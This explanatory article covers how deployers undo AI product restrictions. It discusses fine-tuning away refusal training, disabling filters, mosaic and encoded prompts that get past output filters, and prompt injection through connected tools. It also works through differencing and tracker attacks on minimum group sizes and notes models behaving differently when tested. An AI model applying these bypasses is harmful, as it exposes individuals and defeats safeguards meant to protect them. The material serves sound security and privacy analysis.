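# Product restrictions that deployers can undo by configuration or composition

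## What a design-time restriction is and how a deployer can undo it

A design-time restriction is a limit on what an AI product will do that its maker sets before anyone else can use the product. Researchers mostly call this a safeguard. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to build a weapon. A staff-survey dashboard may show averages only for groups of five or more, so that managers can't identify one person's answers. An AI agent (a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks) may have permission to read a calendar but not to send email.

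The makers of these products often sell or publish them for another organisation to run. That organisation picks the options, loads the data, connects the product to the rest of its software and sometimes retrains the model. It can then control part of what keeps a restriction in place, even when it would rather not have the restriction.

### Provider, deployer, end user

The provider is the organisation that builds a model or product and sets its restrictions. The deployer puts the product to use and controls its settings, data, tools or weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who holds them can run and change the model. The end user uses what the deployer has set up and controls only their own inputs. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the AI company behind the model is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the customer typing a question is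 the end user.

The definitions in the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, are close to these. The amended Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. That exception makes sense for legal duties but less sense for asking what a restriction can withstand. A hobbyist with a downloaded model has the same power over it as a company would, so hobbyists count as deployers here too.

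A deployer can try everything an end user can, such as repeatedly rephrasing a refused request, and can also alter the system that refuses it, which an end user cannot do. With a downloaded model, the deployer can do this in private for as long as it takes. Providers have not always tested with this in mind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and found no sign that any of the three had measured what its models would do with the safeguards removed.

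### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. This gives the model most of its knowledge but does not teach it to refuse requests reliably. It learns to do that through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Each example shifts the model's weights slightly, making similar answers more probable.

Providers rely heavily on human ratings to train models to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, 2025). If raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that draw out bad answers and train the model to refuse those as well.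 They need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the long contest between developers and attackers to this need.

Training of this kind changes how a model tends to respond to a request but does not necessarily remove what the model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A large gap means that the safeguards were suppressing an ability the model already had. A provider can also limit the knowledge itself by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) rates this among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never acquired. However, a deployer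 can still supply the missing material when the model is used, for instance through a search tool.

Fine-tuning is also an ordinary commercial tool. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts to get drafts in house style. The same process taught the model to refuse, and it works just as well on examples that teach it to comply.

An external filter is separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or replaces whatever it recognises as forbidden, without changing the model itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they require extra computing and some attacks get past them. Providers tend to combine filters with training the model to refuse, because a filter still works after the model is retrained, and the model's own refusals remain if the filter is removed. This layering,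 usually called defence in depth, helps most when no single person can remove every layer.

### Where a restriction can sit

A restriction may sit in the weights, in external software that ships with the model, on the provider's servers, or only in a contract. The deployer's access differs in each case.

Refusal training builds restrictions into the model's weights. A deployer who has downloaded the weights can change them directly. A deployer using a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, never holds the weights but can often still have them modified, because many providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers used such a service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, as well as from an open-weight one.

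A provider can put the restriction in software shipped with the model, such as a filter published alongside open weights. The deployer runs both and can switch the filter off.

A provider keeps real control over a model that runs on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that after release, a hosting developer can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases from OpenAI. When evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with its open-weight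 model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. A deployer of a hosted model can still change whatever settings the provider exposes, the order and wording of the questions, and the tools connected to the model, and can use the provider's fine-tuning service if there is one.

Some restrictions exist only in a contract. Nothing technical stops the deployer, and the provider relies on terms that forbid the use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, as of January 2026. It counted an acceptable use policy for 21.2% of them and a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use, alter and pass on a model with hardly any conditions, for 61.4%. The count of policies leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models,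 19.2% of the sample, because Alibaba's policy appears neither in their documentation nor in their licences. Including them would nearly double the share, but it is hard to hold downloaders to a policy they never see. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a permissive licence can override a use policy that accompanies it. Even where the terms do bind, the provider of an open-weight model usually cannot find out when a deployer breaks them.

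### Five routes round a restriction

| Route | What the deployer does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing settings | Loosens an option or a permission | A homework helper hides full solutions by default. The school's IT office ticks the box that shows them. |
| Choosing small groups | Picks groups so that a statistic about many gives away one | A manager looks up the average score of a team of six, then of the same team without its newest member. |
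| Changing the weights | Retrains or edits the model itself | A hobbyist downloads a model that declines to write violent fiction and trains it until it stops declining. |
| Combining permitted answers | Asks for harmless-looking parts and assembles them | An office assistant refuses to profile an employee. A supervisor asks separately for the person's calendar, expenses and messages, and writes the profile from those. |
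| Connecting tools | Joins components that each keep to their own limits | One assistant may read customer records but send nothing out. The company links it to another that may send email. |

In the homework and fiction examples, the deployer has altered the product. In the other three, nothing has changed and every component follows its own rule, but the restriction can still fail, as the manager's dashboard shows. Suppose the minimum group size is five, the six people average 3.5, and the five without the newcomer average 3.8. The totals are 21 and 19, so the newcomer answered 2, even though both groups were big enough to report. This kind of subtraction is called differencing, and the minimum size doesn't prevent it because it applies to each group separately.

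Combining answers exploits the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who splits a question about starting a car without its key across two conversations. A monitor that reads each conversation separately would find only what looks like ordinary curiosity about car ignitions.

When a deployer connects a model to tools, the person who benefits may be someone else. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which covers a standard way of linking models to outside software, describes outsiders who plant instructions in emails or support tickets. These instructions make an agent leak data or give the outsiders access to systems they cannot reach themselves. The deployer's only part in this is setting up the connection they use.

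### What "survives deployment" means

A restriction survives deployment if it holds against a stated attack budget while the product stays useful. The attack budget is the skill, money, computing power and number of attempts available to the attacker in a test.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a provider can only hope to make the job onerous. Asking whether a restriction in the weights can be undone is therefore useful only for a given budget. The difficulty also depends on who is doing it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor: ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made bypasses; skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools; professional teams that can retrain a whole model; and well-resourced actors on a level with the original developer. A professional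 team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which an ordinary user then needs only to download. A budget for the ordinary user therefore has to include whatever stronger actors have already published.

A safeguard's measured effectiveness depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that for major models released up to mid-2025, sophisticated attackers given ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, which they surely aren't quite, the success rate would be about 7% per try, since 0.93 to the tenth power is roughly 0.5. The same safeguard could then be reported as 93% effective against a single try or 50% effective against ten.

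The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers of systems with another purpose comply by having reasonable and adequate safeguards, and the explanatory text says they should account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Deployers fall under the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, which includes circumventing the safeguards to do it. The explanatory text does not define "significant". Retraining a model would presumably qualify, but running a copy that somebody else has already retrained requires no modification by the user, and it is unclear whether providers must account for that.

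Usefulness belongs in the definition because robustness alone is easy to achieve. A model that refuses everything is very hard to misuse, and a minimum group size of 500 protects everyone in a company of 200 because no results can be reported. Real cases are harder because the same capability can have both legitimate and harmful uses. Strong coding ability, an example from Bengio and colleagues, is valuable to legitimate customers but also useful for cyberattacks, and limiting its use for attacks tends to make it less useful to those customers.

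### Removal on purpose and erosion by accident

Some deployers undo a restriction unintentionally. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish a malicious actor, who trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, from a benign one, who fine-tunes it for an ordinary task and unknowingly weakens its refusals. Earlier experiments had shown that even innocuous training data can have this effect. The benign deployer may then publish the model or offer it as a service, which lets malicious end users exploit the weakened refusals. Operators can make a similar mistake with settings. The threat model in *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a system that runs AI agents, includes "a benign but mistaken operator" who sets overly permissive policies.

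Deliberate removal and unintended erosion of a restriction need different tests. To test for deliberate removal, a tester has to act as a determined opponent with a budget. To test for erosion, the tester should do what customers routinely do, with ordinary data and default options, and then check whether the restriction is still in place. Passing the erosion test is very little evidence that the restriction would withstand a deployer who is trying to remove it.

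### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs are the strongest evidence where they are available, because a proof covers every attacker who stays within its assumptions, including attackers nobody has thought of. They suit simple, exact rules such as a minimum group size. They are not currently feasible for large language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, proofs of safety properties do not scale to models of that size, and they assume that the product runs in the conditions under which it was verified. A deployer who changes the settings changes those conditions.

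A controlled experiment can show that a restriction can fail at a given budget, but not that it will hold, because a failed attack shows only that this team did not break it. The same report warns that results vary widely with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model has. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Surveys of public repositories count modified models and their downloads. These counts are good evidence that people outside laboratories remove restrictions and that the skill required is not rare. They are weak evidence about harm because open-weight models are hard to track once they spread, as Casper and colleagues note, and the person downloading one could be a researcher, a novelist or a fraudster.

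Case reports describe real deployers with real motives, which no experiment can supply, but they cannot show how often bypasses happen. People can report a bypass only if someone notices it, and a manager who quietly subtracts one average from another leaves little evidence.

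## What has been proved about minimum group sizes, answer filters and connected components

The staff-survey dashboard might instead use scores from 0 to 100, with a minimum group size of five. If a team of six averages 62 and the same team without its newest member, Ana, averages 60, the manager can work out that Ana scored 6 × 62 − 5 × 60 = 72.

A provider also can't stop this kind of differencing by refusing any group that differs by fewer than five people from one the manager has already seen. Say the company has 21 women and 19 men, and the manager asks for three averages: the whole company (60.75), the women (62), and the men together with Ana (60). Any two of these groups differ by at least 19 people. The second and third groups together contain everyone once, except Ana, who is in both, so adding their totals and subtracting the company's gives her score: 1,302 + 1,200 − 2,430 = 72.

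### Trackers

Denning, Denning and Schwartz turned this trick into a general method in *The Tracker* (1979). They considered a database of n people that answers a query only if the group has at least k members and at most n − k. The upper limit stops anyone from learning about Ana by subtracting the answer for "everyone except Ana" from the answer for "everyone". A tracker is a group that the attacker may query and can use to work out the answers the database refuses to give.

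The most powerful kind, the general tracker, is any group with between 2k and n − 2k members. In the company of 40 with a minimum of five, that means 10 to 30 people, so the men qualify. The attacker adds the total for the men to the total for everyone else, which gives the company total even though a query for the whole company is blocked. The attacker then requests totals for two padded groups, "the men or Ana" and "everyone else or Ana", which add up to the company total plus Ana's score. The tracker's size limits keep both padded groups within the permitted range. The same tracker works for every other employee, and the attack needs at most six queries for each unanswerable statistic.

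Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if n is at least 4k and the queries can sort people into at least 2k + 1 distinct classes. If the minimum group size is five, a company of 20 people with 11 different job titles meets both conditions. Finding a tracker is usually easy. They cite work by Jan Schlörer, who had described an earlier version of the attack, showing that if every value in a category is equally common, more than 99% of the possible groups are often trackers, so an attacker can find one by guessing.

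Raising the minimum group size, k, gives only limited protection. No general tracker exists once k exceeds a quarter of the records, but a pair of groups used together (a "double tracker") works up to a third. Beyond that, the attacker may need a new tracker for each target, but these usually exist even when k is so close to half the records that the database answers hardly any queries.

The proof assumes that the database gives exact answers, lets the attacker combine categories freely with "and", "or" and "not", and stays unchanged during the attack. It also assumes that the attacker knows enough about Ana to write a query that picks her out. Many dashboards offer only a fixed menu of filters, and the theorem doesn't show that these dashboards are unsafe. But Denning and colleagues doubted that limiting the queries would help much, because an attacker can often work out the answer to a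 complicated query by adding and subtracting the answers to simple ones.

They thought more highly of dividing the database into fixed blocks and reporting only on whole blocks, because subtraction can then isolate a block but never a person. In an AI product, though, if the blocks are teams and the deployer can redefine them, the deployer can move Ana to another team and compare the totals before and after. Ordinary arrivals and departures create the same problem, because payroll totals from the day before and the day after Ana joined reveal her salary if nobody else's has changed.

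In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton argued that existing access controls were unsuitable because they kept no record of what the database had already disclosed.

### How much noise is enough

A provider could add error to its answers instead of giving exact ones. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error is needed to protect privacy. In their model, each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain illness. The attacker may choose any group and ask how many 1s it contains, and each answer may be wrong by up to E.

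Their first theorem concerns an attacker with unlimited time who asks about every possible group. This attacker looks for any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Some people may have a 1 in the attacker's list and a 0 in the true list. For that group, the true count is zero and the attacker's count is the size of the group. The database's answer is within E of both, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument covers mistakes in the other direction, so the attacker gets at most 4E people wrong. With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 96% of people right.

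Asking about every group is impossible in practice, since 1,000 people form about 10^301 groups. The second theorem is therefore more worrying. If the error is much smaller than the square root of n, the number of people, an attacker can recover nearly the whole list with only modestly more than n random queries and a fast, standard optimisation method. For 10,000 people, the square root is 100. The theorem describes what happens as databases grow and doesn't set an exact cutoff at 100, but rounding counts to the nearest ten would clearly add too little error to prevent the attack.

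This result also requires that the attacker can ask about arbitrary groups, and a manager who can filter only by department and age band can't. The number of queries matters too. Dinur and Nissim showed that for randomly generated databases, noise of roughly the square root of the number of queries can be enough to protect against an attacker with limited resources. So a provider could reasonably hope that a short, fixed list of statistics is safe.

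Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, tested an attack that tried to infer one sensitive attribute of a person from counts published on US census data, where there were fewer counts than people. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the attack detected 14% of true cases. The attacker knew every other attribute of the target, knew that nobody else shared that combination, and had a similar dataset to learn from. A manager looking at their own staff could plausibly know the first two.

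### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know. It applies to procedures with some randomness in them. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in whether they include one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

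Adding or removing Ana can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Many systems use a slightly looser version that adds a tiny probability δ to this bound.

The simplest way to meet the definition for a sum is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at z is e^(−|z|/b)/(2b), where b is the scale of the noise. With scores from 0 to 100, Ana can change a sum by at most 100. Shifting the noise by 100 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(100/b), so a scale of 100 gives ε = 1.

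If the manager repeats the two queries with this noise, the dashboard adds noise of scale 100 to the sum for the six and, independently, to the sum for the five. Laplace noise of scale b has a standard deviation of about 1.41b, which is about 141 for each sum. The difference between the sums still centres on 72, but its standard deviation is 200, which makes it practically worthless on a scale from 0 to 100.

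The team's average is nearly as useless. Dividing the noise by six leaves a standard deviation of about 24 points, so a true average of 62 could easily come out as 40 or 85. The noise in the average is about 3.5 points for the company of 40 and about 0.07 for a company of 2,000. Differential privacy works well for large groups, but for a team of six the provider has to choose between protecting Ana and reporting a useful average. Better-designed noise can reduce that trade-off but not remove it.

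#### Why the losses add up

Unlike minimum group sizes, differential privacy gives a guarantee that composes. If one result can shift the odds about a person by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and a second result with independent noise can shift them by at most e^ε₂, then together they can shift the odds by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the privacy losses add. This holds even if the attacker chooses the second query after seeing the first answer.

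In the example, each of the five colleagues is in both sums and has a total loss of at most 2. Ana is only in the first sum, so her loss is at most 1. Someone who initially thought two possible scores for Ana were equally likely could become at most about 73% sure of either one, even if they knew everyone else's score.

Adding up the losses shows that t queries have a total loss of at most tε. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) uses a tighter formula for certain kinds of noise in a product that tells marketers which articles LinkedIn's members read. Under that formula the total still grows with every query, but 100 queries with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of about 2.8 instead of 10, if one accepts a δ of one in a million.

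#### Who keeps the count

A provider therefore has to set a privacy budget, a maximum total loss, and stop answering once it is used up. Without one, the manager can repeat the pair of queries 400 times and average the results. The standard deviation falls from 200 to 10, which puts Ana's score at roughly 72 give or take 10. Each answer is still differentially private with ε = 1, but Ana's total loss is now up to 400. The change in the odds is then limited only to a factor of e^400, which is too large to give her any practical protection.

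The provider must hold the running total, because a deployer who can reset it can start again whenever it reaches the limit. The noise setting matters just as much. With a scale of 1 instead of 100, ε is 100 and the manager learns Ana's score to within about 2 points, yet the seller could still advertise that the dashboard "uses differential privacy". NIST, the US standards institute, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) with exaggerated vendor promises in mind. A vendor may promise that its software makes re-identification impossible, and buyers need a consistent way to judge such claims.

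In LinkedIn's working system, the provider gives each analyst a privacy budget, tracks it across data centres and refuses queries once the analyst has used it up. Rogers and colleagues chose differential privacy for the system because size thresholds could not stop marketers from singling out one member by differencing.

The proof depends on conditions that the mathematics can't guarantee. Rogers and colleagues assume that analysts don't collude. If ten of them pool their answers, the bound on the total loss is ten times as large. In a workplace product, the deployer usually creates the accounts and could get more budget by creating more of them, so one budget for the whole organisation would be safer than one per account. LinkedIn's budgets also refill over time, on the assumption that new data replaces old, but the data from an annual staff survey doesn't change between refills.

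The protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. If Ana fills in the survey every month and the noise is only enough to hide one response, her twelve responses together have much weaker protection. Differential privacy limits only what people learn from the published results, so an employer who also holds the raw answers can read them.

#### Why testing is a poor substitute on small groups

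A provider without a proof might test for leaks instead. Tapre (2026), in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, calculated how large a group must be for such a test to be meaningful. Synthetic tables are artificial datasets that imitate real ones. Tapre, who develops a commercial product for making them, wanted an automatic check that would block any table exposing real people. The check runs an attack on the table and counts how many members of each group the attack can identify.

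Suppose the attack wrongly flags 1% of outsiders and the provider tolerates a leak of 5%. A group leaking at that limit needs 49 members for the attack to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. A group with no leak needs 152 members to pass reliably. By the same formula, the attack would get no hits on a leaking group of five 74% of the time. The groups that a minimum size is supposed to protect are far too small for this kind of test.

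Pooling the groups into one score doesn't solve the problem. If the table exposes every member of a group that makes up 3% of the data and nobody else, the overall leak is 3%, which is within a 5% limit. Tapre confirmed this with planted leaks in two public datasets. The calculation applies to attacks that guess who was in the data, not to exact subtraction, which a provider can check by algebra on a group of any size.

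### Filters that judge one answer at a time

Like a minimum group size, an answer filter checks one item at a time. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments against relying on such a filter for language models. The arguments differ a good deal in how much they should worry a provider.

The first rests on Rice's theorem. Rice showed in 1953 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can recognise every piece of malicious code that a model might write. The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly cover real computers, although virus scanners have missed malicious code on those for decades.

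Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a filter permits "Good morning" and forbids a certain recipe. A code can swap these two texts, so if the user has told the model to answer in that code, the user can decode "Good morning" into the recipe. A filter that sees only the output and doesn't know the code can't rule this out. Since the same is true of every permitted text, a filter that must never pass forbidden content has to block everything.

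This proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes, as models with programming tools increasingly can. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the request, so it doesn't cover a filter that checks both sides of the conversation, which might well detect a strange instruction about encoding. Most importantly, it assumes that the filter must be perfect, so it matters little to a provider who would accept stopping 99% of attempts.

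The third argument is more troubling because the user needs no code. The user asks for permitted pieces in separate conversations and puts them together, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their main example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can all be harmless, and legitimate software contains similar ones. The user combines them into the forbidden program outside the filtered conversations. Filtering the requests doesn't help much either, because each request is as harmless as its answer.

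Even if a model may say only "yes" or "no", a user could recover a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, provided the model will answer any question about the text. This again requires a model that follows the user's instructions exactly and a provider who doesn't examine the requests.

Mosaic prompts are limited mainly by what the user already knows, because someone has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the output of a model that prints single letters can be assembled into any forbidden text, but only by someone who could already spell it out. Splitting a task is therefore much more useful when the plan is common knowledge and the pieces are hard to make than when the plan is secret. A provider can't rely on this limit in every case, because a model may also reveal the plan, or a connected tool may combine the pieces automatically.

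The provider could check all the combinations in advance if the product offered only a fixed list of questions with fixed answers, but a list of 1,000 answers already has about eight trillion combinations of five. Glukhov and colleagues instead suggest an approach from computer security, in which the provider decides which users and sources of input to trust and controls what the others can reach. This is sensible advice for a restriction aimed at the end user, but it helps less against a deployer, who often decides which users count as trusted.

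#### Measuring what several answers reveal

If no single answer is forbidden, a provider needs another way to decide when a conversation has revealed too much. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the user has learned. They distinguish a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a specific forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who only wants to know the answer, even if it takes many harmless replies. Most tests of jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) look only for security adversaries.

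Their measure compares the adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the conversation:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

If the adversary goes from 10% to 90% sure of the right answer, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but it leaves the adversary almost as ignorant as before. The leakage is only about 0.02 because the measure multiplies the logarithm by the final confidence. The measure also doesn't count growing confidence in wrong or harmless answers, which a provider has no reason to prevent.

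Glukhov and colleagues say a filter provides information censorship if the expected leakage over k questions stays below a limit ε, for the worst choice of questions and every adversary the provider considers. They took the idea from differential privacy and see a parallel with its history. Data holders once thought that removing names from records was enough to protect privacy, until researchers identified people from combinations of the remaining details.

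The parallel with differential privacy is not exact, however. If a filter limits the leakage of each answer to ε, the total over k answers is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero under some conditions, for example if the model's answers follow deterministically from a single fact. In general it may not be, and two answers that reveal almost nothing separately might reveal a lot together. The bound is also stated for questions fixed in advance, whereas a real adversary reads one answer before choosing the next question. Differential privacy's bound needs no extra term and still holds when each question depends on earlier answers.

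Glukhov and colleagues describe one mechanism that would meet the limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. If the worst single answer leaks 1, and the provider wants to keep total leakage under 0.5 over 50 questions with the extra term at zero, then ε is 0.01 per question and t is 1%. Honest users would then get a real answer to about one question in a hundred wherever the mechanism applies.

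This mechanism is crude, and a better one would withhold less. But another theorem limits how much an honest user can learn through any filter that meets the standard. The closer the user's question is to a forbidden one, the lower the limit. A gardener asking about roses could lose almost nothing, but a microbiologist working on dangerous pathogens would lose a lot, because a filter that keeps the information from an attacker also keeps it from the microbiologist.

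All of this assumes that the provider can estimate what adversaries already believe and how much the worst possible answer would tell them. That is feasible for a list of multiple-choice questions, such as the one Glukhov and colleagues used to compare split-up questions with ordinary jailbreaks. Nobody knows how to calculate the worst case for everything people might ask a general chatbot. The definition is still a useful target for tests, which can measure how much closer a set of permitted answers brings someone to a forbidden one.

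### Connected components

Differencing and mosaic prompts combine answers from one product. A deployer can also combine products, and in the 1980s computer-security researchers studied what happens when someone joins two systems that are each secure. They mostly had in mind military computers that handled both secret and unclassified information. On these computers, a user without clearance should see only unclassified outputs, and those outputs should reveal nothing about the secret inputs.

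*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains the two definitions of "reveal nothing" that were in use. Noninterference, from Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, is for systems whose outputs are fully determined by their inputs. It requires the unclassified outputs to stay the same when all the secret inputs are deleted. Deducibility security, from David Sutherland, extends the idea to systems that involve chance or unpredictable timing. Whatever the uncleared user sees must be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so the user can never rule one out.

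McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each have a property of this kind and lose it when they are connected. In a simplified version of the counterexample, components A and B each count the secret messages going in or out, including secret messages they send at random. When A sends B a stop signal, each component publishes, as unclassified information, whether its count is odd or even. Either component is secure alone, because an even count is compatible with any number of secret inputs if the component could have sent one more message to make the total even.

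When the two components are connected so that each receives the messages the other sends, every message between them appears in both counts. If they exchange four messages and A also receives three secret inputs from outside, A counts seven and publishes "odd", while B counts four and publishes "even". If they exchanged five messages instead, A would publish "even" and B "odd", so they would still disagree. They can disagree only if an odd number of secret inputs came from outside, so an uncleared observer who sees both results learns that somebody sent at least one, even though neither component has malfunctioned.

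McCullough proved in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) that connecting systems with a stronger property, which he called restrictiveness, always produces a restrictive system. Roughly, restrictiveness requires that a secret input never changes what the system can visibly do next, whatever happens immediately afterwards. Component B is not restrictive. If a secret message arrives just before the stop signal, B has no time to send another one to balance its count, so the secret message determines what B publishes.

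Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) later proved a conjecture of McCullough's that connecting systems preserves noninterference as long as there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can come back to influence it. They also gave a way of connecting systems that preserves the property when there is feedback. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (2014), Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two systems can each satisfy the condition that several practical program checkers enforce, yet form an insecure system when they run side by side.

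McCullough's theorem gives a provider a guarantee only if every component is restrictive, and proving that a component is restrictive requires an exact description of what it can do. Such a description is realistic for a message queue or a small file server, but nobody has one for a large language model. Designers of agents therefore usually try to enforce rules on the flow of information in the software around the model.

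These definitions also require only that other possibilities remain open, however unlikely they are. In principle, an observer could become 99% sure of a secret while all of the definitions still hold. Differential privacy with a small ε would not allow that.

For most AI products, a ban on all influence is also too strict. An assistant that reads a private calendar and offers a visitor a free slot on Tuesday has let secret information affect a public message, but that is what the customer bought it to do. The designer has to make exceptions for such cases, and the theorem doesn't cover what passes through them. Somebody also has to label each piece of information as secret or public. A deployer who does the labeling can mark customer records as public and send them anywhere, even though the theorem still holds.

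## Tests of products that report only on groups

The theorems about minimum group sizes assume that customers can choose groups freely and get exact answers. Commercial products rarely allow this, and some give a written description instead of a number, so it takes experiments to find out how well the restriction holds in practice.

Some products are meant to show customers information about groups while hiding individual records. Workplace analytics software measures employee activity, such as emails, meetings and chats, and shows managers team averages. Advertising platforms let a customer describe an audience, such as engineers in Leeds who like sailing, and report how many people saw the advert. A newer kind of product summarises what people say to chatbots by sorting conversations into topics and describing each topic in a sentence or two.

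### Who sets the minimum at work

Viva Insights, Microsoft's workplace analytics product, lets the deployer set the minimum group size to any number from five upwards. Microsoft controls only that lower limit. According to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, the deployer's Insights Administrator chooses the minimum. Under the roles Microsoft defines, analysts run the queries but can't change the privacy settings.

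Defaults matter too, because many customers never change them. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard shows how staff use the AI assistant. Microsoft (2024) lowered the dashboard's default minimum group size from 25 to 10 and let administrators set it as low as 5.

A separate setting controls which managers can see figures for their own team. Its lowest value is also five, but Microsoft's *Configure manager settings* states that the count includes the manager, so a manager with four staff qualifies. A manager who knows their own figures can subtract them to get the average for the other four.

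The minimum group size also applies only to charts in certain report templates and to the group comparisons that leaders and managers see. Analysts can get other output that has one row per employee, with names removed. A colleague may still recognise the only person who attended 40 meetings in a week. Employees can keep their behavioural data out of these rows only if the administrator has enabled an opt-out, and the opt-out doesn't cover their Copilot usage data.

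Partitions, a setting in the same product that limits analysts to part of the company's data, are harder to undo. An administrator can switch them on but can't switch them off without contacting Microsoft. A provider could treat the minimum group size the same way, letting the customer raise it freely but requiring them to ask before lowering it.

### Customers who choose the audience

Researchers have tested advertising systems more directly, since anyone can open an account and buy an advert. In *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, Aleksandra Korolova (2010) aimed Facebook adverts at audiences of one. Korolova combined known facts about a person until they fitted nobody else, then ran copies of the advert, each targeting a different value of a detail the person had hidden, such as their age. Facebook's report showed which copy had reached someone, revealing the detail. Facebook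 then stopped accepting campaigns with an estimated audience below about 20. Korolova objected that an attacker could reach that minimum with fake accounts.

In *Unique on Facebook*, José González-Cabañas and colleagues (2021) estimated that 22 randomly chosen interests, from those Facebook assigns to a user, would single out that user in the world with 90% probability, and that the user's four rarest would be enough. They then ran 21 ad campaigns aimed at three members of their own team, and nine reached only the intended person. The targets knew their own interests, which a stranger would have to find out, though an employer or an ex-partner might already know a fair number of them.

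Rogers and colleagues at LinkedIn considered this kind of customer. Their example is a marketer who asks which articles are most popular among chief executives in India, and then among chief executives who are either in India or at LinkedIn. The second group adds one person, so comparing the answers could reveal what that person reads. The system guards against this with noise and a privacy budget, which also make it less useful. Where one member could affect any number of counts, it returns only a fixed number of results, such as the top ten articles. It also deducts from the analyst's privacy budget both for making a query and for the information returned. These limits matter little to a marketer looking for popular topics, but they greatly restrict one who wants a full breakdown of many small segments.

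A provider could instead publish a fixed set of statistics, so that users can't choose the groups. Mao and colleagues tested this design in their partly successful attack on census counts. The attack first checks whether only one value of the target's sensitive attribute is consistent with all the published counts. If so, the attacker knows the value for certain. If several values fit, the attack uses a similar dataset to estimate which is most likely. The researchers had replaced everyone's sensitive attribute with a random value before computing the counts, so the attacker couldn't succeed by knowing what people of that age or district are usually like. Everything the attacker learned about the target came from the counts, even though the attacker hadn't chosen any of them.

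### How Clio protects conversations

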